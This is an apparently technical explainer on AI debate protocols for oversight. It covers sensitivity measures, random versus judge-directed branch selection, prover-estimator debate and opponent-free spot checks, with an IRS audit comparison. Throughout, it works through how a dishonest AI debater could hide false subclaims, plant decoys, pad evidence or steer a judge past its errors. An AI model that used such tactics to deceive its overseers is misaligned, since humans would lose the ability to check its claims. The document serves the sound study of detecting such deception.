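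| Papers counted in favour | False entries a lie needs | ρ | Chance per draw | Chance over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% | 1 in 312.5 million |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 11% | 1 in 65,000 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 18% | 1 in 4,800 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 26% | 1 in 882 |
| 75 | 26 | 2.9 | 35% | 1 in 200 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 51% | 1 in 30 |

A limit of 4 therefore forces Alice to claim at least 66 papers, and faking a bigger majority requires more false entries. Bob's chance of drawing a false entry is the same whether she invented the 17 false entries one by one or they all rely on the same faulty dataset.

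However, the draw covers only what Alice has listed. If she leaves out 40 papers that go against the assumption, every entry on her list can be true even though the full literature has 73 papers against it and 66 in favour. Verifying that the split is valid therefore requires checking that the list is complete, which could be the hardest part.

### Measuring sensitivity

The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues relies on the same condition, which they call stability. Under their definition, if each of Alice's answers has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the result has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the errors coincide in the most damaging way. For example, if each paper has a 1% chance of error, a majority of 66 fails at most 3.9% of the time, while a majority of 50 could fail up to half the time.

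The exact definition starts from the sets of errors that would overturn the result. Li and colleagues call such a set a sensitive block. If one changed Alice's answers to the subclaims in the block, and no others, the agreed rule would give the opposite result. When she counts 66 papers in favour, any 17 of those form a sensitive block. Now give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that no subclaim carries a total of more than 1 from all the blocks it belongs to. The sensitivity is the largest total weight that fits:

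ρ = the maximum of the sum of all w_B, where for every subclaim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1

This is a linear program, which makes a sum as large or small as possible while keeping other sums within fixed limits. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes it as a packing problem. In a debate, the solution shows how Alice could best hide her errors. If she picks a block at random, with probability proportional to the weights, and answers every subclaim in it falsely, each subclaim has at most a 1/ρ chance of being false. Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is then at most 1/ρ, whatever odds he uses.

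Every linear program of this kind has a partner, called the dual, whose best value is the same. Here the dual puts weights t₁, t₂ and so on, none below zero, on the subclaims instead of the blocks:

ρ = the minimum of t₁ + t₂ + … + t_b, where in every sensitive block the weights add up to at least 1

Bob solves this version and turns the weights into odds by dividing each one by their total:

chance of drawing subclaim i = t_i / (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_b)

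The subclaims in every sensitive block have a combined weight of at least 1 out of a total of ρ, so Bob's draw lands in any given block with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero. This is the same hiding game as in the single split, with 1/ρ in place of 1/b. The block weights give Alice's best strategy for hiding, and Bob's best strategy for searching comes from the subclaim weights.

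The odds become uneven when some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose the agreed rule for the old road bridge is that the piers must stand on firm ground and the bridge must have passed at least two of three load tests. Alice answers yes to all four subclaims. The smallest sensitive blocks are the piers alone and any two of the tests. The best weights are 1 for the piers and 1/2 for each test, which makes ρ = 2.5, so Bob draws the piers 40% of the time and each test 20%. He then catches Alice 40% of the time whether she lies about the piers or about two tests. An even draw would catch a lie about the piers only 25% of the time, so she would lie about the piers (arithmetic).

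Either debater can also prove a bound on ρ without having to trust the other's calculation. The total of any valid set of weights on the subclaims is an upper bound on ρ, and the total of any valid set of weights on the blocks is a lower bound. So Bob can't win by falsely objecting that a split is too sensitive. The rule does have to be simple enough to calculate with, because four subclaims can form only 15 blocks, but 99 subclaims of differing importance could form far too many to list.

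The measure comes from query complexity, the study of how many parts of an input an algorithm must read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) credits it to Tal and to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, and relates it to an older measure by Aaronson, the average number of questions a verifier needs to ask when picking them at random. Li and colleagues contributed the observation that the same question arises in debate.

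### From one round to five

If Alice's answer to the top claim is wrong, she loses with at least the following chance, whatever she does:

detection chance ≥ (1/ρ)^d = 1/ρ^d

Here ρ is the limit the developers set and d is the number of rounds. The proof follows a wrong answer down the tree. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and her split passes both checks. If all her answers to the subclaims were correct, the agreed rule would give the correct answer to the claim, so at least one of those answers is wrong. Correcting all the wrong ones together would change the result, so they form a sensitive block, and Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing one of them. If he does, Alice has to defend another wrong answer in the next round. The same reasoning applies there regardless of what happened earlier, so the chances multiply. Alice loses if she is still defending a wrong answer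 at the bottom, where the judge sees the error, or sooner if she fails a check.

Bob uses only the agreed rule and Alice's written answers, which an ordinary computer program could also do. This is why obfuscated arguments don't defeat the protocol. Nobody has to be able to locate an error, as long as the argument would need many errors to produce a false result.

If the judge makes no mistakes, an honest Alice always wins, provided that in every round she can find a split that passes the test and can answer all its subclaims. For claims where she can do this, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, however the other plays. This result is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate, in which Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

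The table shows how much the rule for when a claim holds matters in the running example. Only that rule varies; the tree still has 4 subclaims and 5 rounds, and Alice answers yes to every subclaim (arithmetic).

| A claim holds if | ρ | Detection chance | Debates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four subclaims are true | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| One particular subclaim and two of the other three are true | 2.5 | 1 in 98 | 292 |
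| Any three are true | 2 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| Any two are true | 1.33 | 24% | 12 |
| Any one is true | 1 | 100% | 1 |

When all four subclaims must be true, ρ equals b and the calculated odds are the same as for a uniform draw, so the protocol brings no improvement. It also allows such an argument, because a split into four is within a limit of 4. The low chance of detection is due entirely to the depth.

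Sensitivity also depends on which answer Alice gives, because a long chain of reasoning is fragile only when she asserts it. If a claim requires all four subclaims to be true, she only has to name one false subclaim to deny it. Bob then examines that subclaim, so ρ is 1 and he catches her every time she is wrong.

Sturdy rules make very wide arguments checkable, but lies in deep arguments are still hard to catch. A five-round tree with 99 subclaims per claim has about 9.5 billion leaf claims. If Alice counts 66 in favour at each split, she needs at least 1.4 million false leaf claims (17⁵) to pass off a false claim, yet the chance of catching her is only 1 in 882. That is slightly better than the chance for the 1,024 leaf claims of the running example. If the evidence were instead a single list of 1,024 leaf claims, with 683 counted in favour and a majority needed, one random draw would catch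 her a quarter of the time (arithmetic). Where the subject allows it, a long list of independent evidence is much easier to check at random than a deep chain of arguments.

### Why no other protocol does much better

The earlier limit on any checker's questions, m/b^d, is a special case of a more general result by Li and colleagues. Suppose every split in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ when Alice's answers are correct, and a checker asks a person m questions. Then some other set of human verdicts makes the top claim false but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d. A checker that is right 95% of the time therefore needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions, which is 794 in the five-round tree with 66 of 99 in favour. Repeating Bob's debate in that tree until he has a 95% chance of catching a lie takes about 2,640 rulings. That is about 3.3 times the minimum, so a better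 protocol could reduce the number by at most that factor.

The proof shows where errors could go undetected. Under any plan of questions, some sensitive block at the first split gets at most a 1/ρ share of the checker's attention. Under each subclaim in that block, another block gets at most a 1/ρ share of what is left, and so on down to the leaf claims. Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the result covers each particular argument, not only the hardest ones. They assume that each leaf claim depends on a different question, since a single answer would settle all the claims if they depended on the same one.

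Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human ruling, but the debaters would still have to work through every leaf claim.

Both the guarantee and the limit are for the worst case, with human judgement treated as a black box. A judge with good hunches can do better on average. Suppose a judge knows that one laboratory has had to retract several papers, and 10 of Alice's 66 favourable papers come from there. If Alice misreported 8 of those 10, a judge who picks among them has a hit rate of 80% instead of 26%. But that judge has no guarantee, because at least 50 of the 99 papers fail to support a false claim and Alice can choose which 17 of them to misreport. If she expects the judge to go straight to that laboratory, she will misreport only papers from elsewhere, and the hit rate falls to zero.

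A sturdy argument does make such hunches harder to exploit, because Alice has to hide 17 errors instead of one. If the judge might pick any of 50 favourable papers, only 16 favourable papers are left outside that group, so the judge always has some chance of finding an error. In the running example, Alice needs only one neglected subclaim to hide her error.

Li and colleagues see two ways past the limit. A future protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their Bob never uses, or it might open the black box. Classical results on proofs get much of their power from examining how a computation works inside, but doing this for human judgement would more or less require reading the code that produces it, which they think is implausible.

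### True arguments that fail the test

This protection also penalizes honest debaters whose arguments are true but delicate. Suppose 58 of the 99 papers support the assumption, making Alice's claim true. The sensitivity of her honest answers is 58/9, or about 6.4, so under a limit of 4 she loses despite answering honestly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this in their own protocol because it can't distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are delicate, and they prefer to reject both. Alice needs only one sturdy argument, so she may be able to find another, perhaps from a different kind of evidence. But some true claims may have no sturdy argument that she can find.

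The test may also give her a reason to exaggerate. If she counts 66 papers when only 58 support her, 8 entries are false, and Bob catches one of them in 12% of draws. She then wins 88% of one-round debates instead of none (arithmetic). Her answer to the top claim is correct, but training would reward her for padding the evidence. Li and colleagues' guarantee of honesty doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when her honest answers pass the test.

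Developers can raise the limit to let more true arguments through, but then they need more debates to catch lies. A limit of 7 would admit the 58 papers, but the guaranteed chance of catching a false claim over five rounds would fall from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 16,807.

Both groups of researchers defend the restriction by arguing that human judgement is imprecise, so people should distrust any conclusion that depends on getting every judgement right. A small calculation supports them. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and a judge who reads them all has a 5% chance of misjudging each one. That judge would find a majority in favour only about 58% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. With 66 supporting papers, the judge would find one practically every time. For a question like this, an argument that depends on every judgement being right is therefore unreliable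 even if Alice doesn't lie.

The defence is weaker for mathematics, where a thousand-step proof can be sound even though one wrong step would invalidate it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might have to write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and use debate only for fuzzier evidence. They call it an optimistic hope that all relevant problems divide neatly into these two classes.

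Software falls in between. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' code-review example, Alice has to supply enough tests that her case holds up even if Bob doubts any one of them. Those tests strongly support the claim that the program usually works. The claim that it contains no hidden backdoor is harder to support this way, because a few lines could make it false and the tests might never run them. People would most want to check this kind of claim in code from an AI system they don't trust.

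### Spot checks without an opponent

Bob only calculates and samples, so the protocol might not need an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without one. They object that debate requires two equally able AI models, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. Instead, they have a single AI system carry out a long computation that requires human judgement at many points. They call the computation ε-robust if changing up to a share ε of the human answers never changes the result.

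In their simplest protocol, Alice runs the whole computation and records every question and answer. She then sends the verifier a short code calculated from the complete list, which commits her to it because the list would no longer match the code if she changed an entry. She proves cryptographically that she has a list that matches the code and leads to her claimed result. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random, Alice reveals them, and a person checks the answers.

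If no more than a share ε of the answers are wrong, the result is correct anyway. If more are wrong, the chance that every check misses is at most

(1 − ε)^(2/ε) < 1/e², or about 13.5%

With ε at 5%, the verifier needs 40 checks, whether Alice's list has a thousand entries or a billion. The verifier can lower the 13.5% by checking more entries. This version assumes that Alice can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against a dishonest system with unlimited computing power, but these require more work from the verifier.

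Li and colleagues point out that, for a single split, the robustness condition is a special case of theirs in which every answer has the same weight. Equal weights waste some of the checks. With 66 of 99 papers in favour, an even draw over the whole list finds a false entry 17% of the time (17/99). Bob skips the 33 papers that Alice has conceded, so he finds one 26% of the time. Alice's workload differs more. She has to complete a computation that the parties fix at the start, which would mean 9.5 billion answers for the five-round tree of papers. In a recursive debate, she writes only the splits on the path that the draws take.

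It is uncertain how many real tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues introduce their work with the example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. As stated, that task isn't robust, because one bad passage makes the contract unacceptable. If one of 1,000 passages is bad, checking 40 at random gives a 4% chance of finding it.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This helps against honest mistakes scattered at random, but their definition has to hold even when the errors fall in the worst possible places. If three people judge each of the 1,000 passages, two wrong answers out of 3,000 are enough to overturn the verdict on one passage, and with it the verdict on the contract (arithmetic). They leave open which tasks redundancy can make robust, and list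 experiments as future work.

Removing the opponent doesn't remove the underlying limit either. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method can efficiently verify every computation that relies on a black box. If the result depends on all of the black box's answers being correct, the verifier has to check each one.

### Spreading one error through a whole proof

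Computer scientists have found a way around this fragility for ordinary mathematical proofs. The author rewrites the proof as a probabilistically checkable proof, in which any error affects a large part of the text, so a verifier who reads only a few randomly chosen places will probably notice it.

One way to spread an error is to use polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x + 1. A polynomial's degree is its highest power of x. Suppose Alice writes down the answers to the 1,024 leaf claims of the running example, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 1,023 takes these values at x = 1, 2, ..., 1,024. She calculates its value at about a million further points, using arithmetic with remainders to keep the numbers small. Changing any answer gives a different polynomial, which can agree with the original at no more than 1,023 points. Comparing the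 two at one of the million points, chosen at random, therefore reveals the error at least 99.9% of the time. Checking one random leaf claim would find it only 1 time in 1,024, or about 0.1% of the time.

The comparison requires the verifier to know the correct value at that point. When the proof concerns a computation whose steps are written out, the verifier can use those steps to check that the values are consistent. Human judgement provides no such steps, and only the first 1,024 points correspond to questions a person can answer. The value at the 500,000th point is a mixture of all 1,024 answers, so checking it would require collecting every answer first, which the method was supposed to avoid.

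Chen and colleagues show that a single question to the black box is enough, even when the computation isn't robust at all, if the black box is a polynomial of low degree and the verifier can ask for its value at any point. Nobody has such a polynomial for human judgement. They have in mind sources such as databases, which a standard method can extend into polynomials, and they present the result as a first step toward black boxes that a simple machine learning model could learn.

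A verifier could at least inspect the code of a model trained to imitate the judge, and might then use classical methods to prove what the model would answer on all 1,024 leaf claims. But the proof would cover only the model's answers, so Alice could win by finding a false leaf claim that the model accepts and a person would not.

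## Schemes that combine judgement and chance

In the running example, a judge with a hit rate of 0.7 exposes the flaw in 17% of debates, and a uniform random draw exposes it in 0.1%. Alice may be able to reduce the 17% to zero, but she can't change the 0.1%. Mixed rules are meant to keep most of the judge's advantage when Alice isn't steering and some of the draw's protection when she is.

### A random draw in a fixed share of cases

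The simplest rule lets the judge pick the branch in most cases and picks it at random in a fixed share, say 20%. When a claim splits into four subclaims, a judge who would otherwise find the false one 70% of the time finds it 61% of the time under this rule (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25). If Alice has steered the judge away from the false subclaim completely, random selection still reaches it in 5% of all cases.

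Over five rounds, the result depends on how often the developers draw lots to choose between the judge's pick and a random one. If they draw once per debate, one debate in five has only random picks, and the judge picks every branch in the others. If they draw at every split, most debates mix the two, with an average of one random pick per debate. The table compares these designs when Alice reduces the judge's hit rate to zero in some rounds and it stays at 0.7 in the rest (arithmetic).

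| Rounds in which Alice steers the judge | Lots once per debate | Lots at every split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| One | 0.0195% | 0.69% |
| Two | 0.0195% | 0.057% |
| Three | 0.0195% | 0.0047% |
| All five | 0.0195% | 0.00003% |

When lots are drawn once per debate, the detection chance is 0.8 × 0.7⁵ + 0.2 × 0.25⁵. If Alice steers even one round, the first term becomes zero and the overall chance falls to 1 in 5,120, all of it from the random debates. Steering more rounds doesn't help her, since she can't influence those debates.

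With lots at every split, the chance that the debate follows the false subclaim through all five rounds is 0.61⁵ if she doesn't steer. If she steers one round, the chance is 0.05 × 0.61⁴, because the die has to replace the judge's pick and land on the false subclaim only in that round. If she steers all five, the die has to do both every time, which happens once in 3.2 million debates.

The better design therefore depends on where Alice can mislead the judge. If she can do so only at the first split, drawing lots at every split is 35 times as likely to expose the flaw as drawing lots once per debate. But some tricks, such as exploiting a model judge's preference for the first item in a list, work at every level. In that case, drawing lots once per debate is 625 times as likely to expose the flaw as drawing them at every split.

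Without steering, drawing lots once per debate works better than drawing lots at every split if the judge is equally good in every round. A random pick usually spoils a debate that the judge would have directed correctly, so concentrating the random picks in fewer debates spoils fewer of them. If each of five splits has a 20% chance of a random pick, only about a third of debates (0.8⁵) have none.

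Developers who don't know where Alice steers can combine drawing lots once per debate with drawing lots at every split. If they choose every branch at random in 10% of debates and draw lots at every split in the rest, the detection chance is 7.6% without steering, 0.63% if she steers one round and 0.0098% if she steers all five. The first two figures are about a tenth lower than with lots at every split alone. The last is half the figure for lots once per debate alone.

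All of these guarantees are weaker than a uniform draw's. To keep half of the uniform draw's 1 in 1,024 chance against an Alice who steers every round, the developers would have to choose every branch at random in half of all debates. If they instead mixed judgement and chance at every split, they would have to make 87% of the picks random (0.87⁵ is about 0.5), leaving only 13% to the judge.

Alice must commit to her subclaims before she learns whether the judge or chance will pick the branch, just as she must commit before learning the result of a random draw. Otherwise, she could save her decoys for the splits where the judge picks. If the whole debate is random, she may guess this from a strange first pick, but the guess helps her little in an even tree.

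### Shortlists, weighted draws and parallel branches

Under another rule, the judge names two of the four subclaims and a coin flip picks one. If the judge's list includes the false subclaim with probability c, the chance of picking it is c/2, which is better than a uniform draw only if c is above 0.5. The chance of detection over five rounds is (c/2)⁵, which is 1.8% when c is 0.9 and reaches its maximum of about 3.1% when c is 1.

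A shortlist gives some protection against a single decoy. Suppose the judge's first choice is always the story about tanks crossing the old road bridge in 1944, and any second choice is spread evenly among the other three subclaims. A judge who picks only one subclaim never finds the flaw. With a shortlist of two, the false subclaim takes the second place a third of the time, and the coin picks it in half of those cases, a hit rate of one in six. Alice can respond by writing two decoys, which fill the shortlist and bring the hit rate back to zero.

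The judge could instead strike out only the subclaims they can confirm and draw evenly among the rest. Striking out one true subclaim at every split gives a detection chance of 1 in 243, about four times that of a uniform draw. Decoys don't work against this rule, because a true subclaim that looks doubtful doesn't remove the false one from the draw. The rule can fail when the false subclaim sounds obviously true. For example, if Alice writes that a lorry's weight spreads evenly over the piers, the judge may strike out that false subclaim.

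A weighted draw uses more of what the judge knows. The judge states how likely each branch is to contain the flaw, and the draw follows those figures, with a minimum for every branch. With four branches and a minimum of 5%, the remaining 80% is shared out according to the judge's suspicion:

chance of drawing a branch = 0.05 + 0.8 × the judge's suspicion of that branch

If the judge puts all the suspicion on one branch, the weighted draw is the same as drawing lots at every split with a 20% random share. The two differ when the judge is unsure. Suppose the judge puts 70% on one branch and 10% on each of the other three, and these figures are accurate. Always picking the most suspected branch would give a hit rate of 0.7 and a detection chance of 16.8%. The weighted draw picks that branch 61% of the time and each of the others 13% of the time, which gives a hit rate of 0.466 and a detection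 chance of 2.2%.

In return, Alice has to do more to avoid detection. If she only reduces the judge's suspicion of the false branch to 10% in every round, the detection chance is 0.0037%, over 100 times the chance if she reduced it to zero. But the minimum applies separately at each split, so if she does remove all suspicion, the chance is the same 1 in 3.2 million as before. A weighted draw is therefore most useful when Alice can only partly steer the judge.

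Finally, the debate can follow several branches in parallel, such as the judge's pick and one of the other three, drawn at random. If the judge has a hit rate of 0.7, these two branches include the false subclaim 80% of the time, which gives a 33% chance of exposing the flaw over five rounds. If Alice steers the judge completely, the random branch still includes the false subclaim a third of the time, and the chance of exposing the flaw is 0.41%.

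The drawback is that the number of branches doubles each round. After five rounds there are 32 leaf claims to rule on, and Alice has to write 31 splits instead of 5. The same 32 rulings would be enough for one debate in which the judge picks the branches and 31 in which they are picked at random. Those debates have a 19% chance of exposing the flaw if the judge isn't steered and a 3.0% chance if the judge is, so parallel branches are the better use of the rulings only if the judge is hard to steer (arithmetic).

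More rulings also mean more mistakes. If the judge gets 5% of leaf claims wrong and Alice loses whenever the judge rejects any of the 32, an honest Alice loses 81% of her debates. A second person could recheck every rejected claim. The developers could also score Alice on the share of leaf claims she wins, but a single lie would then lower her score by only 1/32.

A version that requires less work follows two branches only at the first split, so the judge rules on two leaf claims. If Alice steers only that split, the detection chance is 8.0%, compared with zero for a judge who picks one branch. Without steering, it is 19%. Alice can get around this if she can steer the second split.

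### Targeted and random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service runs both targeted and random audits, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes. The targeted audits go mainly to tax returns that a scoring formula marks as risky, and examine particular items. The random audits cover about 15,000 returns a year, picked within groups based on income and tax credits, and examine them almost line by line.

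Besides using the random audits to catch errors, the IRS needs them to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay ($441 billion by one estimate). They also supply the data for the scoring formula, which doesn't use the results of targeted audits. Critics object that random audits burden people who have paid correctly, and the number of random audits has been falling.

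Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether a single scheme could do both jobs. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the true result for every return. In each simulated year, a program chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. A model used 500 pieces of information from each return to predict how much tax an audit would recover. Results arrived a year late, so the program chose at random in the first two years. The researchers repeated the simulation on 20 subsamples.

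The table shows the main results. The quantity being estimated is the average underpayment across all returns. Bias is the estimate's average error over the 20 repetitions, and spread is its standard deviation across them.

| How the program chose returns | Tax recovered | Audits that found under $200 | Bias of the estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
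| Highest predictions plus a random share, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| The same choices, estimate from the random share only | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 4.3% | 37.4% |
| Weighted draw, best setting for revenue | $41.5 million | 37.6% | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Weighted draw, steadier setting | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

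The weighted draw, which Henderson and colleagues call adaptive bin sampling, resembles the one for debates. The program can first select a few returns with the highest predicted risk. It sorts the rest into groups by predicted risk, draws a group with a probability that rises with its average risk, and picks a return from that group with equal probability. Giving every group a minimum probability makes the estimate steadier.

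Each return's chance of selection is known, so the program can correct for the uneven draw. A return that had a 1 in 20 chance counts as 20 returns, and one with an even chance counts as 2. The estimate is then right on average, however strongly the draw favours risky returns. An estimate based on the small random share alone is also right on average in theory, but it varies so much that 20 repetitions still left an error of 4.3%.

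The targeted and mixed rules recovered similar amounts of revenue, with differences within the margin of error. But always auditing the returns with the highest predictions would have given the IRS a badly biased picture of the returns it didn't audit. Choosing 10% of audits at random cut that bias by more than half.

Always following the model's predictions recovered the most tax, even without deliberate exploration. Henderson and colleagues suspect that the model's errors and yearly changes in the returns provided enough variety, and they warn that this may not hold in a larger population. They also tried rules that favoured returns with uncertain predictions. These rules picked more high earners but didn't recover more tax, probably because the model's errors were larger for high incomes. Similarly, a judge who always picks the branch they feel least sure about could be drawn to subjects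 that are merely difficult.

These results don't show how well a mixed rule resists steering. The taxpayers had filed their returns years earlier and couldn't react to the program, and Henderson and colleagues don't consider the effect of audits on evasion. Flaws were also common. Nearly half of the random audits found at least $200, whereas a random debate in the running example finds a false leaf claim one time in 1,024.

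### Measuring how often the judge misses

Random debates can check the judge's choice of branches, much as random audits check how the IRS chooses whom to audit. If judge-directed debates stop turning up false claims, Alice may have become honest, or she may have learned to steer the judge away from her false claims. The judge's record looks the same in both cases. Random debates can distinguish them because they still reach branches that the judge would have ignored.

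The developers can also measure the judge's hit rate. In every random debate, the judge notes which branch they would pick at each split before seeing the draw. If the debate ends at a false leaf claim, every claim on the path above it is false too, so the developers can compare the judge's notes with the path, round by round.

Suppose random debates find 40 flaws. If the judge would have picked the false subclaim at the first split in only 4 of the 40 cases, the judge does worse than chance there, and Alice is probably steering that split. If the judge would have picked correctly about 70% of the time in the later rounds, the developers should draw lots at every split. If the judge does badly in all five rounds, they should make whole debates random.

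Finding 40 flaws takes about 41,000 random debates over false claims. If only a fifth of debates are random, the total is more than 200,000. For sturdier arguments, in which any three of four subclaims are enough to support a claim, a random debate finds a flaw at least one time in 32, so 1,280 random debates would suffice (arithmetic).

The developers also need about 30,700 random debates that find no flaw before they can be 95% confident that fewer than a tenth of Alice's arguments are false. If the judge is wrong about 5% of leaf claims, that many debates would produce around 1,500 false alarms, and someone would have to recheck each one.

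The measured hit rate may overstate how well the judge finds errors. Random debates mostly catch careless arguments, and the judge may well find careless errors easier to spot than one well-hidden lie. Holding more random debates about each flawed argument would help to distinguish careless arguments from those with a single hidden lie, but would take more work. The developers could instead plant known errors and see which branches the judge picks. This takes much less work, but Alice may hide her errors in different places from the planted ones.

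Debates with unequal odds can contribute to the measurement if the developers record the chance of every pick and correct for it, as in the tax study. But with lots at every split, some paths are so unlikely that one flaw found there would count 3.2 million times and outweigh all the other results. Wholly random debates avoid this because every path in an even tree has the same chance, which is a reason to keep some of these debates even where lots at every split catch more lies.

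### Prover-estimator debate

In the prover-estimator debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator, Bob, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover, Alice, picks the subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong. The protocol uses chance to draw provisional answers from Bob's probabilities, not to choose the branch. The debaters' scores depend on these answers, and the human judge rules only on the leaf claim.

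At the start, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. A trusted source of randomness then draws a yes or a no with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low or too high, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
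3. The trusted source draws a provisional "true" or "false" for each subclaim from Bob's probabilities. The agreed rule combines these into a provisional answer to the current claim, 1 for true and 0 for false.
4. Alice and Bob receive their scores for the round, and Alice picks the subclaim for the next one.

Alice's score is:

reward = stake × direction × (provisional answer − Bob's earlier probability)

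The direction is +1 if Alice called Bob's probability too low and −1 if she called it too high. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the last round, the human verdict replaces the provisional answer. Alice can therefore gain by showing either that Bob's probabilities are inconsistent with each other or that they disagree with the human verdict.

Suppose Alice's claim is false because of one flaw that neither debater can find. Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that exactly one of its four subclaims is false, so he gives each subclaim a 3/4 chance of being true. The provisional answers then always include one "false", which is consistent with his view that the claim is false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is true three times out of four, so she gains nothing on average by calling 3/4 too low or too high. After five rounds, Bob gives the leaf claim a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being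 true, which is again right on average (arithmetic). Under a uniform draw, Alice would win 1,023 debates out of 1,024.

When Alice is honest, she needs protection from Bob casting slight doubt on every claim. Suppose her claim is true but Bob gives it a probability of 60%, an error of 0.4. If the probabilities he gives the subclaims don't support that figure, Alice receives a reward immediately. Otherwise, at least one of those probabilities must also be wrong. If the argument is stable, the error in that probability is at least his error on the claim above divided by ρ.

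With ρ at 2, some subclaim must be off by at least 0.2. Alice picks the worst one, and the stake doubles for the next round, so Bob loses as much for an error of 0.2 there as he would have for 0.4 before. He can keep spreading his error more thinly, but the growing stakes cancel the benefit. He takes the loss, at the latest, when the human rules on the leaf claim.

### What the protocol guarantees and what went wrong at first

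Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results. The completeness result concerns an honest Alice. If she can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however Bob plays and however much computing power he has. The soundness result concerns a dishonest one. For any strategy she adopts, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold her average reward over many questions below

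(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that a more powerful Bob can make smaller. An Alice who is right about 60% of the questions therefore gets at most about 60% of what full honesty would earn her. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so Alice can't gain by making her arguments fragile. When an honest Alice has only a fragile argument, Buhl and colleagues describe the outcome as the protocol returning no answer, which is safe but not useful.

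Together, the results limit how often Alice answers wrongly when she settles on a strategy and Bob then plays nearly his best reply to it. If Alice can give stable arguments that she fully understands for all but a small share of the questions, and she plays nearly as well as she can, her error rate is less than about five times that share.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an earlier preprint, which stated Bob's estimates and the stability condition in terms of conditional probabilities. In that preprint, Bob estimated the subclaims one at a time, conditioning each estimate on the provisional answers already drawn. Alice could challenge this conditional estimate in the next round.

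The obfuscated argument shows why this fails. Exactly one of the four subclaims is false, and nobody knows which. If the first three provisional answers come out true, Bob has to say that the fourth subclaim is certainly false. But those three answers were drawn at random, and the fourth subclaim is really true three times out of four. Alice can pick it, call Bob's probability too low and gain 0.75 of the stake on average, although he made no mistake. If Bob ignores the earlier answers and says 3/4 every time, all four provisional answers come out true 32% of the time. That contradicts his view that the claim above is false, and Alice gains from the contradiction instead (arithmetic).

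The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, each subclaim's chance of being true before anyone draws provisional answers. In the example, this is 3/4 for all four subclaims, so Alice has nothing to exploit. The stability condition also changed. The preprint's main theorem relied on a ρ of 1/2, so that errors would shrink on the way up from the subclaims to the claim. In the corrected version, ρ can't be below 1 for any claim that wrong answers could overturn, so errors can at best be kept from growing.

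The protocol still gives a weak training signal for deep or fragile arguments. When all four subclaims must be true, ρ is 4, and an honest Alice in the running example can count on a reward of only 1/4,096. When any three of the four are enough, the reward works out to 1/64. The protocol therefore has an advantage over uniform random picks only when ρ is well below the number of subclaims.

The computation Bob needs also limits the design. In the proof, it grows with 2^(3b) for b subclaims, because he has to describe every combination of true and false subclaims. That factor is 4,096 for four subclaims, but it has 90 digits for the 99 papers in Li and colleagues' example. In their scheme, Bob only has to calculate some weights and make a random draw. The computation in the proof also grows with 1/η², and η must be well below the honest reward for the guarantee to be meaningful.

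The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not how to find him. It constructs Bob by correcting his probabilities until Alice can no longer tell his provisional answers from the real ones, and each correction requires knowing the truth. It also assumes Bob can consult Alice's strategy, so it doesn't cover cases where Alice knows things Bob can't access. For real training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her latest strategy.
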